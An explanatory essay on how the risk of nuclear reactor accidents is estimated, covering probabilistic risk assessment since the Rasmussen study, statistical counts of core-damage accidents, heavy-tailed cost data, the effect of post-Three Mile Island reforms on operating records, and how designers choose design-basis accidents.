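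Such survivals do not prove that the plants were safe, though people can easily read them that way. Woo observes that people who come through an event with little damage tend to become complacent, and that organisations study an event less closely when they lose less from it. RBMK operators could point to years of successful running after Leningrad. The relief valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 had also done no lasting harm.

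Onagawa had a smaller safety margin than its reputation suggests. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the site was 13.8 metres above sea level when a wave of about 13 metres arrived. Four of the plant's five outside power lines failed. Seawater came up through an intake into the basement of Unit 2 and disabled two of its three diesel generators. Tohoku Electric treated this as a warning and built a sea wall that rises 29 metres above sea level before restarting Unit 2 in 2024.

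## Estimating the chance of an accident from three cases

A regulator deciding whether a plant is safe enough, or whether a sea wall is worth its cost, needs to know roughly how often reactors suffer core damage. Engineers express this as a core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. They can calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, using the many failures that plants have recorded, or they can divide the number of past accidents by the reactor-years of operation. Using failure rates gives a figure for a particular plant but omits anything the analysts did not think of, while counting past accidents includes every cause but relies on three accidents at very different plants.

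### Building the figure from parts

Regulators wanted to know the chance of a major accident long before anyone could calculate it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a frustrating search that lasted for decades. When the Atomic Energy Commission studied the consequences of a large accident in 1957, some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability because doing so would imply that it could be known. An NRC history from 2016 recounts a second attempt in the 1960s, when a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having such an accident. The commission did not publish the contractor's work.

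In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger effort. About 60 people worked on it over three years, at a cost of four million dollars. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. It combined the failure probabilities of a plant's parts and operators to estimate the chance of an accident. The team analysed two plants in detail: Surry in Virginia, which has pressurised water reactors, and Peach Bottom, which has boiling water reactors.

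The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path ends with the core either cooled or melted. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to everything that could cause it, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that a technician left closed. Because industry had plenty of data on pumps and valves, the team could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if no such system ever had.

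One branch for Surry shows the arithmetic. Experience suggested that a plant would lose power from the grid about once in five years. The backup pumps that feed the steam generators would then fail about 1.5 times in 10,000. One time in five, nobody would restore the grid within about an hour, soon enough to use the normal cooling system instead. The chance of core damage by this route was therefore:

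0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per reactor-year

Rasmussen's team examined thousands of branches and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that meant one core melt every 200 years on average. The NRC's precursor analysts later used the same method, but started from failures that had already happened.

### What Rasmussen's team foresaw

The detailed results were more useful than the total. Regulators had focused on large pipes bursting, but the team found that small leaks, through holes half an inch to two inches wide, were ten times as likely. The emergency pumps for small leaks were not much more reliable than those for large ones, so small leaks accounted for about a third of the chance of core damage at Surry, more than any other cause. The team also found that mistakes by operators and maintenance staff contributed heavily to the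 failure of many safety systems, because people make errors more often than equipment breaks.

Three and a half years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak that the operators made worse. They misread an instrument and switched off pumps they needed, a sequence that none of the team's branches included. It is much harder to assign a probability to a crew misunderstanding the state of the plant than to a technician forgetting to open a valve, because one wrong belief can lead the crew to defeat several safety systems in turn. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, was still complaining that risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes than plant workers made.

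The NRC had almost abandoned the method by the time of the accident. The summary of Rasmussen's study, the part most people read, gave 100 reactors the same chance of killing 1,000 people as a meteorite striking an American city, 1 in a million per year. After complaints in Congress that the comparison made the estimates look more certain than they were, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. This was the committee that recommended the analysis of precursors. According to the University of Victoria's *Reports Summary Wash 1400*, the committee praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had "greatly understated" the range of error.

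In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Probabilistic risk assessment was dead "for two months", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), until Three Mile Island showed that Rasmussen's team had been right about small leaks and human error. The team's estimate of the overall accident rate was less clearly right, because with about 60 American reactors running, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year gave only about a 1 per cent chance of a melted core between the study's publication and the accident.

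### Failures with a common cause

Analysts can get absurd results, like the contractor's figures of the 1960s, when they multiply small probabilities as if failures were independent. Two pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will fail together 1 time in a million if their failures are independent, but far more often if they share a weakness, as the two generators in the precursor example might. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures.

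Rasmussen's team knew about the problem and searched for such links. It found, for example, that Surry's two reactors shared a standby diesel generator that could serve only one of them if the grid failed. But it had little data on how an earthquake might damage two safety systems at once. It estimated that an earthquake at the limit of the design basis would disable any one system 1 time in 1,000. The chance of losing two systems was between 1 in a million, if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000, if one always accompanied the other. The team chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, and noted that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. It then concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk.

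Fukushima Daiichi had thirteen emergency generators, and the tsunami left only one supplying power. If the other twelve had failed independently, each with the 4 per cent probability used in the precursor example, the chance of losing them all would have been about 1 in 60,000 trillion. The real chance was roughly the chance of a large enough wave, so accurate data on generators would add almost nothing if the estimate for the wave was wrong.

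Later assessments covered more hazards, including fires, floods and accidents at plants not running at full power. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that drew on 15 more years of experience and estimated somewhat lower risks than Rasmussen's team had. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) gives calculated core damage frequencies of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for most water-cooled plants, and about 2 in a million for a new reactor in Finland. But the paper also notes that analysts usually treat each reactor separately and assume that its operator has a good safety culture. At Fukushima, however, one wave disabled several reactors, and in 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom, one of the two plants Rasmussen's team had studied, because operators had been sleeping on shift.

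Experience cannot confirm figures as low as the Finnish one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is no higher than 2 in a million, an industry would have to run for about 1.5 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take the present world fleet about 3,600 years.

### Counting the accidents

The IAEA had counted 20,551 reactor-years by mid-January 2026, and the total should have grown to about 20,900 by early December. Dividing the number of accidents by this total gives the average rate so far, but the result depends on what counts as an accident.

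| What to count | Number | Rate per reactor-year | At that rate, 415 reactors would have one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release of radioactive material | 2 | 0.00010 | 25 years |
| Major accidents | 3 | 0.00014 | 17 years |
| Melted or destroyed cores | 5 | 0.00024 | 10 years |

Of the five cores, one was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018) counts four accidents at Fukushima, which makes six since 1979, or one every seven years. Adding the partial fuel melts at early and experimental reactors would raise the rate further.

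Each of these counts is valid, but for a different question. An estimate of how soon another disaster will happen should count Fukushima once, because one tsunami caused all the damage there. All three of its cores should count in an estimate of how many cores will be lost. Even then, treating the five cores as five independent pieces of evidence would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

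Three accidents are consistent with a wide range of possible rates. Statisticians usually assume that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, λ, so the chance of having none in *t* reactor-years is e^(−λ*t*). Under these assumptions, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.00003 to 0.00042 per reactor-year. A rate below that range would have made three or more accidents by now very unlikely, and a rate above it would have made three or fewer very unlikely. For today's fleet, the range is equivalent to between one accident about every 80 years and one every six.

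Rasmussen's figure of 0.00005 falls inside the interval. At that rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide by now would be about one, and the chance of three or more would be about 9 per cent. Three accidents therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the figure was too low, at least for the world as a whole. An article in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), concluded from operating experience that the figure could not be too low. It came out before anyone knew how much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted.

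### How long a quiet period has to last

All three accidents happened in the first 14,500 reactor-years or so. The roughly 6,400 since Fukushima have passed without another, but this could easily have happened even if safety had not improved. If the old rate of 3 in 14,500 had continued, the expected number of accidents since Fukushima would have been 6,400 × 3 ÷ 14,500, or about 1.3, and the chance of having none would have been e^(−1.3), or about 27 per cent.

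Statisticians conventionally reject an explanation when it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. Rejecting the old rate by this standard would take about 14,500 reactor-years without an accident. The present fleet accumulates 415 a year, so the accident-free period would have to last about 35 years, until 2046.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old rate as known exactly, when that rate also comes from three accidents. A fairer test is to calculate the chance that three accidents scattered at random over 20,900 reactor-years would all fall in the first 14,500. That chance is (14,500 ÷ 20,900)³, or about 33 per cent. By this test, the quiet period would have to last about 60 years, until the early 2070s.

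The fleet will also have changed by then. Every RBMK outside Russia has closed, so Chernobyl may have little bearing on the risk from the reactors most countries now run. *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), from the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, gives an average reactor age of 17 years in Asia and 43 in the Americas. About half the world's operating reactors have run for 40 years or more, according to the IAEA's *Age Distribution*. Operators of older plants have had more time to find and fix faults, but pipes and cables have also had more time to wear out. A single average accident rate for the whole fleet may not match the risk at any plant.

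Analysts who want a rate for modern reactors can drop the older accidents, but then they have even less evidence. If they keep only the period since Fukushima, they have zero accidents in 6,400 reactor-years, which is compatible with a rate as high as 0.0005 per reactor-year, more than three times the long-run average.

### Combining the two routes

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use both the calculation and the count. An analyst starts with an estimate, called a prior, and decides how much evidence it is worth. Suppose someone in 1975 had accepted Rasmussen's figure but trusted it only as much as a record of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. This allows for somewhat more error than the factor of five that Rasmussen's team attached to its probabilities, as the Lewis committee's criticism suggests it should. The analyst then adds the actual record to the imaginary one:

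(1 + 3) ÷ (20,000 + 20,900) = 0.0001 per reactor-year

The combined estimate is 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years (0.0001), twice Rasmussen's figure and about two thirds of the rate from counting alone. For today's fleet, that means an accident about every 25 years. The 95 per cent range is 0.00003 to 0.0002, narrower than the range from the count. But part of that precision comes from the analyst's decision about how much weight to give Rasmussen's calculation. An analyst who gave it ten times as much, treating it as equivalent to 10 accidents in 200,000 reactor-years, would get 0.00006 from the same three accidents.

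The 1975 figure suits this purpose because it was published before any of the accidents. Modern assessments already include lessons from them, so combining a modern figure with the accident count would use the same evidence twice. A modern figure also describes an improved plant, and the accident record of older plants can test it only indirectly.

### What 174 smaller accidents add

Another way to deal with the shortage of major accidents is to include smaller ones. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation and lost production, and added $6 million for each death. For most of the analysis they used only accidents that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

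The rate of these costly accidents had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, though the count alone does not show why. It then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, perhaps partly because operators began to report more small events.

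The largest accidents showed no such improvement. Fukushima, at 166 billion dollars, accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174. Since 1980 the costs have followed what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the chance that an accident costs more than *x* million dollars as:

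P = (20 ÷ *x*)^0.55

By this formula, losses ten times as large are only about 3.5 times as rare. Adding one more person to a sample hardly changes its average height, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average. But with heavy-tailed losses, the average over decades of records can look reassuringly low until one more accident raises it sharply.

Sornette and colleagues had earlier suggested how such a pattern could arise. In their account, an incident at each stage either stops or breaks through a barrier and causes further damage in proportion to the damage already done. If each stage multiplies the damage by ten, and an incident has a 28 per cent chance of reaching the next stage, the losses roughly follow this formula. Better maintenance would then reduce the number of incidents, but the same share would become disasters unless plants also got better at stopping incidents from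 escalating.

Cost-benefit tests such as the NRC's backfit rule require an average cost per accident, but the formula, taken literally, makes that average infinite. Wheatley and colleagues therefore tried different limits on the worst possible loss. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the average loss is about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. If the worst accident could cost ten times as much, the average is about $5.4 billion, and if it could cost a hundred times as much, about $20 billion. Past accidents don't show which limit is right, but the choice changes the estimated value of a safety measure more than tenfold.

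Sornette and colleagues also compared an earlier set of 99 events with the Rasmussen study's estimates and concluded that the study had understated the frequency of billion-dollar losses by a factor of about 100. The comparison is not quite fair, because the study left out damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacement electricity, which made up most of the cost of Three Mile Island. But the study's worst case was 14 billion dollars of damage, with a chance of 1 in a billion per reactor-year, and Fukushima cost more than twice that amount even after adjusting for inflation.

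### Looking back on a ten-year forecast

In April 2015 Wheatley and colleagues forecast a 50 per cent chance of another loss at least as large as Three Mile Island's within ten years. They gave the same odds for a loss like Chernobyl's within 27 years and one like Fukushima's within 50.

The forecast's ten-year period ended in April 2025. No reactor accident during that time, or since, has cost as much as the forecasters' figure of 2.8 billion dollars for Three Mile Island. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave even odds that no accident that costly would happen. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the forecast was right or that the true rate was half as high should now give the forecast a 41 per cent chance of being right, down from 50.

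It isn't even certain that nothing happened, because the dataset includes events that most people wouldn't call accidents. Its third-largest loss, 15.5 billion dollars, is for a 1995 sodium leak at Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor, which exposed nobody to dangerous radiation. From late 2021, the French utility EDF shut down about a dozen reactors to look for and repair cracked pipes, which cost it many billions of euros in lost electricity. It would be hard to justify counting Monju but not these shutdowns.

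The forecast also rests on much less evidence than 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues expected about 1.2 accidents a year costing more than 20 million dollars. They estimated how the largest losses are distributed from only five of the 59 accidents since 1980, those that had cost about 1.1 billion dollars or more. This gave one loss on the scale of Three Mile Island every 15 years, or about a 50 per cent chance of one within ten years. A simple count gives nearly the same rate. Three accidents from 1980 to 2014 (Chernobyl, Monju and Fukushima) cost more than Three Mile Island, or one every 12 years. The smaller accidents help to show how often accidents happen, but the forecast of disasters still depends mainly on the few most costly ones.

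The published odds also came from the paper's most pessimistic model. In that model, the chance of a loss as large as Fukushima's was 1.3 per cent a year, compared with 0.54 per cent in the most optimistic. Wheatley and colleagues warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

The data have weaknesses as well. The team searched for reports in English, which made American accidents easier to find. This may partly explain why it found three times as many costly accidents per reactor-year in North America as in Western Europe, though American plants may also have had more accidents. Several of the largest early losses occurred at sites such as Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made parts for nuclear weapons. The dataset puts the cost of Chernobyl at 32 billion dollars, although Belarus alone claims 235 billion. Using the Belarusian figure would cut Fukushima's share of the total from nearly 60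 per cent to about 35.

The "dragon kings" of the title are disasters too large to fit the pattern of smaller ones. Wheatley and colleagues found four among the recorded releases of radioactive material, but one is Three Mile Island, which scores 7.9 on their scale, compared with 8.0 for Chernobyl. The scale adds up radioactivity without allowing for how dangerous each substance is, and most of what escaped at Three Mile Island was gas that dispersed without doing much harm. The analysis covers only 15 releases, so one doubtful score matters a good deal.

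The team published a revised version in the journal Risk Analysis in 2017. In it, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents combined. The team estimated a 50 per cent chance of a loss like Three Mile Island's within 10 to 20 years, and of one like Fukushima's within 60 to 150 years. They said they could not yet measure the effect of the reforms that followed Fukushima.

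In a 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting used the number of past core melts to estimate a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years. At that rate, at least one more would be expected in the following decade. None occurred, but even if the estimate was exactly right, there was about a one in three chance of a decade without a core melt.

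## Whether the reforms made reactors safer

Nobody will be able to tell from the number of accidents whether the reforms worked until about the middle of the century, and perhaps not even then. Operators and regulators therefore track unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures, which happen more often, along with workers' radiation doses and the share of the time a plant runs. Most of these measures have improved greatly since 1980. It is harder to show that the reforms caused the improvement, or that a plant that runs smoothly is unlikely to melt down.

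### The everyday record

An unplanned scram puts sudden stress on a plant's equipment. It also relies on safety systems that might fail, and it usually happens just after something else has gone wrong. The early scram rates in the table come from data on 47 older American plants that David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell collected for *Learning by Accident* (1996). The recent rate comes from Johnson and Ma's *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a study for the NRC.

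| Measure, United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per reactor per year | 5.4 in 1976–79, 3.7 in 1980–85, 1.8 in 1986–91 | 0.5 in 2020–22 |
| Losses of grid power at running reactors | 12 in 1988–89 | 2 in 2020–22 |
| Workers' combined dose per reactor per year | about 790 person-rem in 1980 | 53 person-rem in 2024 |
| Output as a share of the maximum possible (capacity factor) | 63 per cent in the 1980s | 91 per cent in about 2010 |

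The scram rates are not quite comparable. Johnson and Ma also count shutdowns that operators triggered by hand, which raises the recent figure, so the real fall is probably larger than it looks. The earlier count of grid losses comes from Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events Data Tables* (2014). The capacity factors come from Wallace, who credits INPO with the improvement.

Reactors elsewhere improved too. WANO's worldwide average fell from nearly two automatic scrams per 7,000 hours of operation in 1990 to well under one by 2010. According to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), reactors worldwide produced 83.7 per cent of their maximum output in 2025. This share rose most in the 1980s and 1990s, and there is no overall decline as reactors age. The average excludes reactors that generated nothing all year, so Japan's idle plants do not lower it.

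Worker dose is the least informative of these measures about meltdowns. Workers receive most of it during maintenance, and the reforms themselves raised it in the early 1980s because workers had to install new equipment in radioactive parts of the plant. Some of the later fall reflects the end of that work. The 2024 figure comes from the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*. In the same report, boiling water reactors abroad had an average combined dose of 20 person-rem each, against 95 in the United States. That comparison is misleading because Japanese reactors make up 30 per cent of the international data, and many have stood idle since 2011, needing little work, while still officially counting as operational.

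There is less public data on safety-system failures. Johnson and Ma list no stuck-open relief valves among the events at American reactors in 2020–22, which is encouraging given how often such valves had failed before Three Mile Island. Diesel generators look worse, since the three-year count of generator faults in the NRC's precursor programme recently equalled its highest level. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) assesses the reliability of emergency power at 93 American reactors, but only from 1998, long after most of the post-1979 changes.

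National and world averages also hide the worst-performing plants, which matter most for safety. WANO reported most of its indicators as medians, according to the trade site World Construction Network, so a few plants could deteriorate badly without changing the published figures.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

David and colleagues tried to find out whether the risk had fallen at individual plants. They followed their 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and divided the record into 5,349 runs, each lasting from one shutdown to the next. They then estimated the risk that a run would end in an unplanned shutdown on a given day, using a model common in medical research:

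*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the risk common to all plants after *t* days of running, and *a* raises or lowers it for a particular plant in a particular period. The term *bx* adjusts for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous shutdown and whether the plant was in its first year. Without these adjustments, a plant could appear to improve only because it had just finished a long overhaul.

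Compared with 1976–79, average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. It fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none. The study cannot prove that the reforms caused the decline, but we can use it to test some rival explanations.

The plants improved faster in their second decade than in their first. New plants normally improve as their staff find badly fitted parts and refine procedures, but those gains usually slow after about ten years. David and colleagues argue that the reforms explain the pattern better, because retraining staff and rebuilding control rooms took years. American plants had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

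Closures of the worst plants cannot explain much of the fall before 1991, because David and colleagues followed the same plants throughout. Later closures don't fit this explanation well either. The NRC's dose report lists 16 of the 47 plants as closed by the end of 2024, and ten of those were among the 24 with the lowest risk of unplanned shutdowns before the accident. Many were small plants that had become too expensive to run.

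Better instruments probably account for some of the improvement. More accurate gauges cause fewer false alarms, and in some cases they allowed operators to adjust the settings at which a reactor shuts itself down. David and colleagues doubt that American operators reduced scrams (rapid shutdowns) just by tolerating more abnormal conditions, because the NRC was watching closely and from 1984 required them to report every event that activated an emergency system.

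In the late 1970s, each plant averaged about one unplanned shutdown a year that its operator blamed on staff error. By 1986–91 that rate had fallen by nearly 80 per cent, while the rate of shutdowns blamed on equipment had fallen by about 65 per cent. The reforms focused mainly on training, so if they worked, one would expect human error to fall more. However, some of the difference may come from changes in how shutdowns were classified, because the share that fitted neither category grew.

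The worst plants, which the NRC and INPO pressed hardest, improved most, but this is weaker evidence for the reforms than David and colleagues suggest. They measured each plant's improvement against the average risk for all plants, which favours plants that started with a high risk. Measured against each plant's own starting point, risk fell by an average of nearly 60 per cent at the 15 or so worst plants and about 40 per cent at the 15 best. A general improvement would produce much the same pattern if some of the worst plants had also been unlucky in the late 1970s. But bad luck at particular plants cannot explain why the average risk for all 47 halved.

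The hardest problem is separating the effects of the different reforms. After Three Mile Island, the NRC rewrote its rules and INPO began its inspections. Every American utility operating or building a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so nobody can compare members with non-members. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in tighter safety regulation, but notes that state and local utility commissions also began to disallow more of the plants' operating costs. Utilities that could not pass their costs on to customers had a new reason to avoid breakdowns.

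The worldwide gains of the 1980s and 1990s also suggest that American reforms explain only part of the improvement. Operators in other countries had no INPO, and WANO did not begin until 1989, but they were gaining experience with the same kinds of reactor and they too earned more when their plants kept running.

Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That research, Khan's *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), appears to be a master's thesis. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry, then linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. A simulation like this can show how shared experience might improve a plant, but the size of the benefit depends on what the modeller assumes about how utilities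 learn, so it does not measure what INPO achieved.

### Owners who lose money when a plant stops

The sale of about half of America's reactors is a better test of how the profit motive affects safety. Under the old system, state regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs, so a shutdown had a limited effect on its profits. From the late 1990s, many states opened their wholesale markets to competition, and utilities sold reactors to independent companies, which earned nothing from a plant while it was shut down. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

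*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold plants with changes at the others over the same years, so the effects of nationwide changes, such as a new NRC rule, should largely cancel out. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received lower radiation doses. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The sold plants also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points according to an earlier study by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram.

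The result has not held up well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but there is also little evidence for the fear that competition would make the everyday record visibly worse.

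In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) argued that the profit motive makes reactors safer only if the regulator is strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. An owner about to close a plant for good may also skip repairs that would not pay for themselves before it closes.

*Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) examines the regulator more directly. It found that less experienced inspectors tend to go to plants far from the NRC's regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points, which the paper equates to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry. Such a small change in test scores is weak support for so large an estimate. The direction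 of the effect is still interesting, because emergency training is more relevant to severe accidents than most everyday measures are.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. The NRC did not assign long reviews at random, so something else about those plants or their owners could explain the pattern. But the finding is relevant to the current effort to license reactors much faster, and is worth checking against the next group of plants.

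### Whether a reliable plant is a safe one

All these studies measure minor problems, and none establishes whether such problems are closely related to the risk of catastrophe. Hausman had to assume that they are, because nobody can measure that risk directly.

There is good reason to expect some connection, because fewer starting events mean fewer chances for a severe accident to develop. Rasmussen's team had assumed 0.2 losses of grid power per reactor per year. In 2020–22, about 93 reactors had two losses between them, or about 0.007 per reactor per year. If nothing else had changed, core damage by the route the team calculated for Surry would now be nearly 30 times less likely. Two events are too few to fix the rate precisely, but Johnson and Ma also found a clear downward trend over ten years.

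The same managers also oversee routine work and preparations for an emergency. David and colleagues compared reactors in 11 groups, each sharing a site and an owner. In ten of the groups, the reactors did not differ significantly in their risk of unplanned shutdowns, whereas similar reactors under different owners could differ widely. The shutdown rate therefore seems to reflect the company as well as the reactor. *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that failures of management, regulation and design underlay the immediate causes of all three disasters. If weak management leads to both unplanned shutdowns and meltdowns, frequent shutdowns are a warning that a meltdown is more likely.

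A lack of breakdowns is much less reassuring. Before the accident, Three Mile Island Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned shutdowns of the 47 plants, at a quarter of the average. Yet it had the same owner and the same valve flaw as Unit 2, the reactor next to it that melted. Unit 2 had been in commercial operation for only three months, so its own record was too short to show much.

Peach Bottom's record is also hard to interpret. The risk of an unplanned shutdown at its Unit 3 was about half as high in 1980–85 as in the late 1970s, a statistically significant improvement. Yet by 1984 INPO had found the plant in decline. Its operators slept on shift, which does not cause an unplanned shutdown if nothing goes wrong.

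The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer before workers found the hole in its reactor lid. Acid can eat through steel for years without shutting a reactor down. Postponing the inspection that would have revealed the damage kept the plant running, which was the measure of success, but it also let the corrosion continue.

The main weakness in the argument from profit is that an owner who loses money whenever a plant stops has good reason to maintain a pump that might break down next month, but also has a reason not to stop the plant to look for damage that may not exist. TEPCO's engineers hid cracks in the 1990s because they feared long shutdowns. Judging plants by their scram rate rewards both careful maintenance and concealment.

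Before 2011, Japanese reactors as a group had one of the world's lowest rates of unplanned scrams, or emergency shutdowns. TEPCO's plants did less well on the share of time they were running. The company had to stop reactors for inspections after the falsification scandal, and an earthquake closed its largest plant in 2007. An analyst could have rated TEPCO good or poor depending on the measure, but neither measure reflected the height of its emergency generators above the sea.

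For example, suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is 1 in 20,000 from equipment failures and staff errors, and 1 in 1,000 from a tsunami. Even if better training and maintenance cut the first figure by 90 per cent, the total risk would fall by only about 4 per cent, though everyone at the plant would see the improvement in their daily work.

Wheatley and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility, that better control of a complex system reduces small failures but causes larger ones, which might explain the heavy-tailed losses since 1980. The evidence that reform had this effect is very weak. The extreme losses come mainly from Chernobyl, where the Soviet authorities had not adopted the American reforms, and Fukushima, where a tsunami caused the accident. A milder concern is more plausible, that staff who rarely see anything go wrong get little practice in dealing with it and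 must rely on simulators instead.

Operators have looked for measures that give earlier warning. World Construction Network describes workplace injuries as a clue to a plant's safety culture but advises against relying too heavily on any single indicator. That advice is sound, since the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without a serious injury when it exploded in 2010.

NucNet reports that WANO now collects about 60 indicators every quarter from more than 400 reactors, including whether a plant's maintenance backlog is growing. A backlog is a better warning than a scram because it can build up while the plant still runs well. But it would not have revealed a low sea wall. Smooth operation doesn't show how high water can rise before it reaches the switchgear, so someone has to work that out, as European operators did in their stress tests.

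## Preparing for accidents that have never happened

The engineers who designed the first commercial reactors had no accidents at such plants to learn from, so they had to imagine them. They chose a set of accidents and natural hazards that each plant should withstand, then added layers of protection in case they had chosen badly. Engineers still work this way, because three accidents cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

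### Why engineers could not rely on trial and error

Engineers have traditionally made machines safer by building them, seeing how they fail and building better ones. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors, argued that this method was no longer acceptable for reactors. He thought the consequences of a large enough error would be too great for any country, and eventually the whole world, to treat as a lesson.

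Designers can add backup safety devices until the chance of failure is as small as they like, but they cannot make it zero. Häfele traced this to ignorance that research can reduce but never remove. Physicists know the law by which an apple falls, but to predict where a particular apple will land, they also need its position and speed at some moment. Similarly, engineers may understand how a control rod works without knowing the exact condition of every part of a particular reactor. Häfele called the remaining danger "residual risk". Nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would settle an argument about this risk, so the argument stays hypothetical, a condition he named "hypotheticality".

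Engineers can test a reactor's parts separately, but they then have to assume how the parts will behave together. Testing the whole system avoids that assumption, but Häfele pointed out that such a test may show only that one device worked at one time and place. American engineers had this problem in 1970 and 1971, when they pumped emergency cooling water into a small model of a reactor. Steam swept most of the water out before it reached the heated core. Critics concluded that emergency cooling might fail at real plants, and the Atomic Energy Commission replied that the model was too unlike a real plant to support that conclusion. Later tests in a larger experimental reactor were more reassuring, but that reactor was also a fraction of the size of a commercial one.

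Häfele saw formal argument as a substitute for trial and error. When a company applies for a licence, its engineers have to defend a particular design against critics by a deadline, then revise it and defend it again. Häfele had been through this himself and found that he never had to think as hard in the private consultations beforehand. But critics can expose only the gaps they think of. American hearings on emergency cooling took more than 100 days in 1972 and 1973, and they dealt mainly with a large pipe breaking, which was not how the accident at Three Mile Island began.

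Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical*, a history of reactor safety that concentrates on France, treats Häfele's concept as a way to play down the danger and win public acceptance. Häfele did favour nuclear power and thought many of its opponents' claims were wrong, but he also called public concern "not unfounded". His argument implies that neither an engineer who is confident in a reactor's safety nor a neighbour who fears it can prove their case.

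### How designers choose what a plant must withstand

At first American regulators relied on distance. In 1950 an advisory committee proposed an empty zone around each reactor with a radius of

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17 miles on every side, which would put it too far from the cities that use its electricity. In the mid-1950s the committee let companies build closer to cities if they enclosed the reactor in a strong containment. The containment therefore began partly as an economic measure, a replacement for empty land.

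Regulators then had to decide what the containment should withstand. They asked designers to identify the "maximum credible accident" and show that it would not seriously harm the public. An accident counted as credible if a single equipment failure or operator error could cause it. Some experts thought an accident could be dismissed as incredible if it required more than three or four independent faults. Clifford Beck, who led the commission's work on the rules, admitted in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible" to define a credible accident objectively, and that nobody could be sure of having examined every possibility. Regulators kept the method and renamed the maximum credible accident the "design-basis accident".

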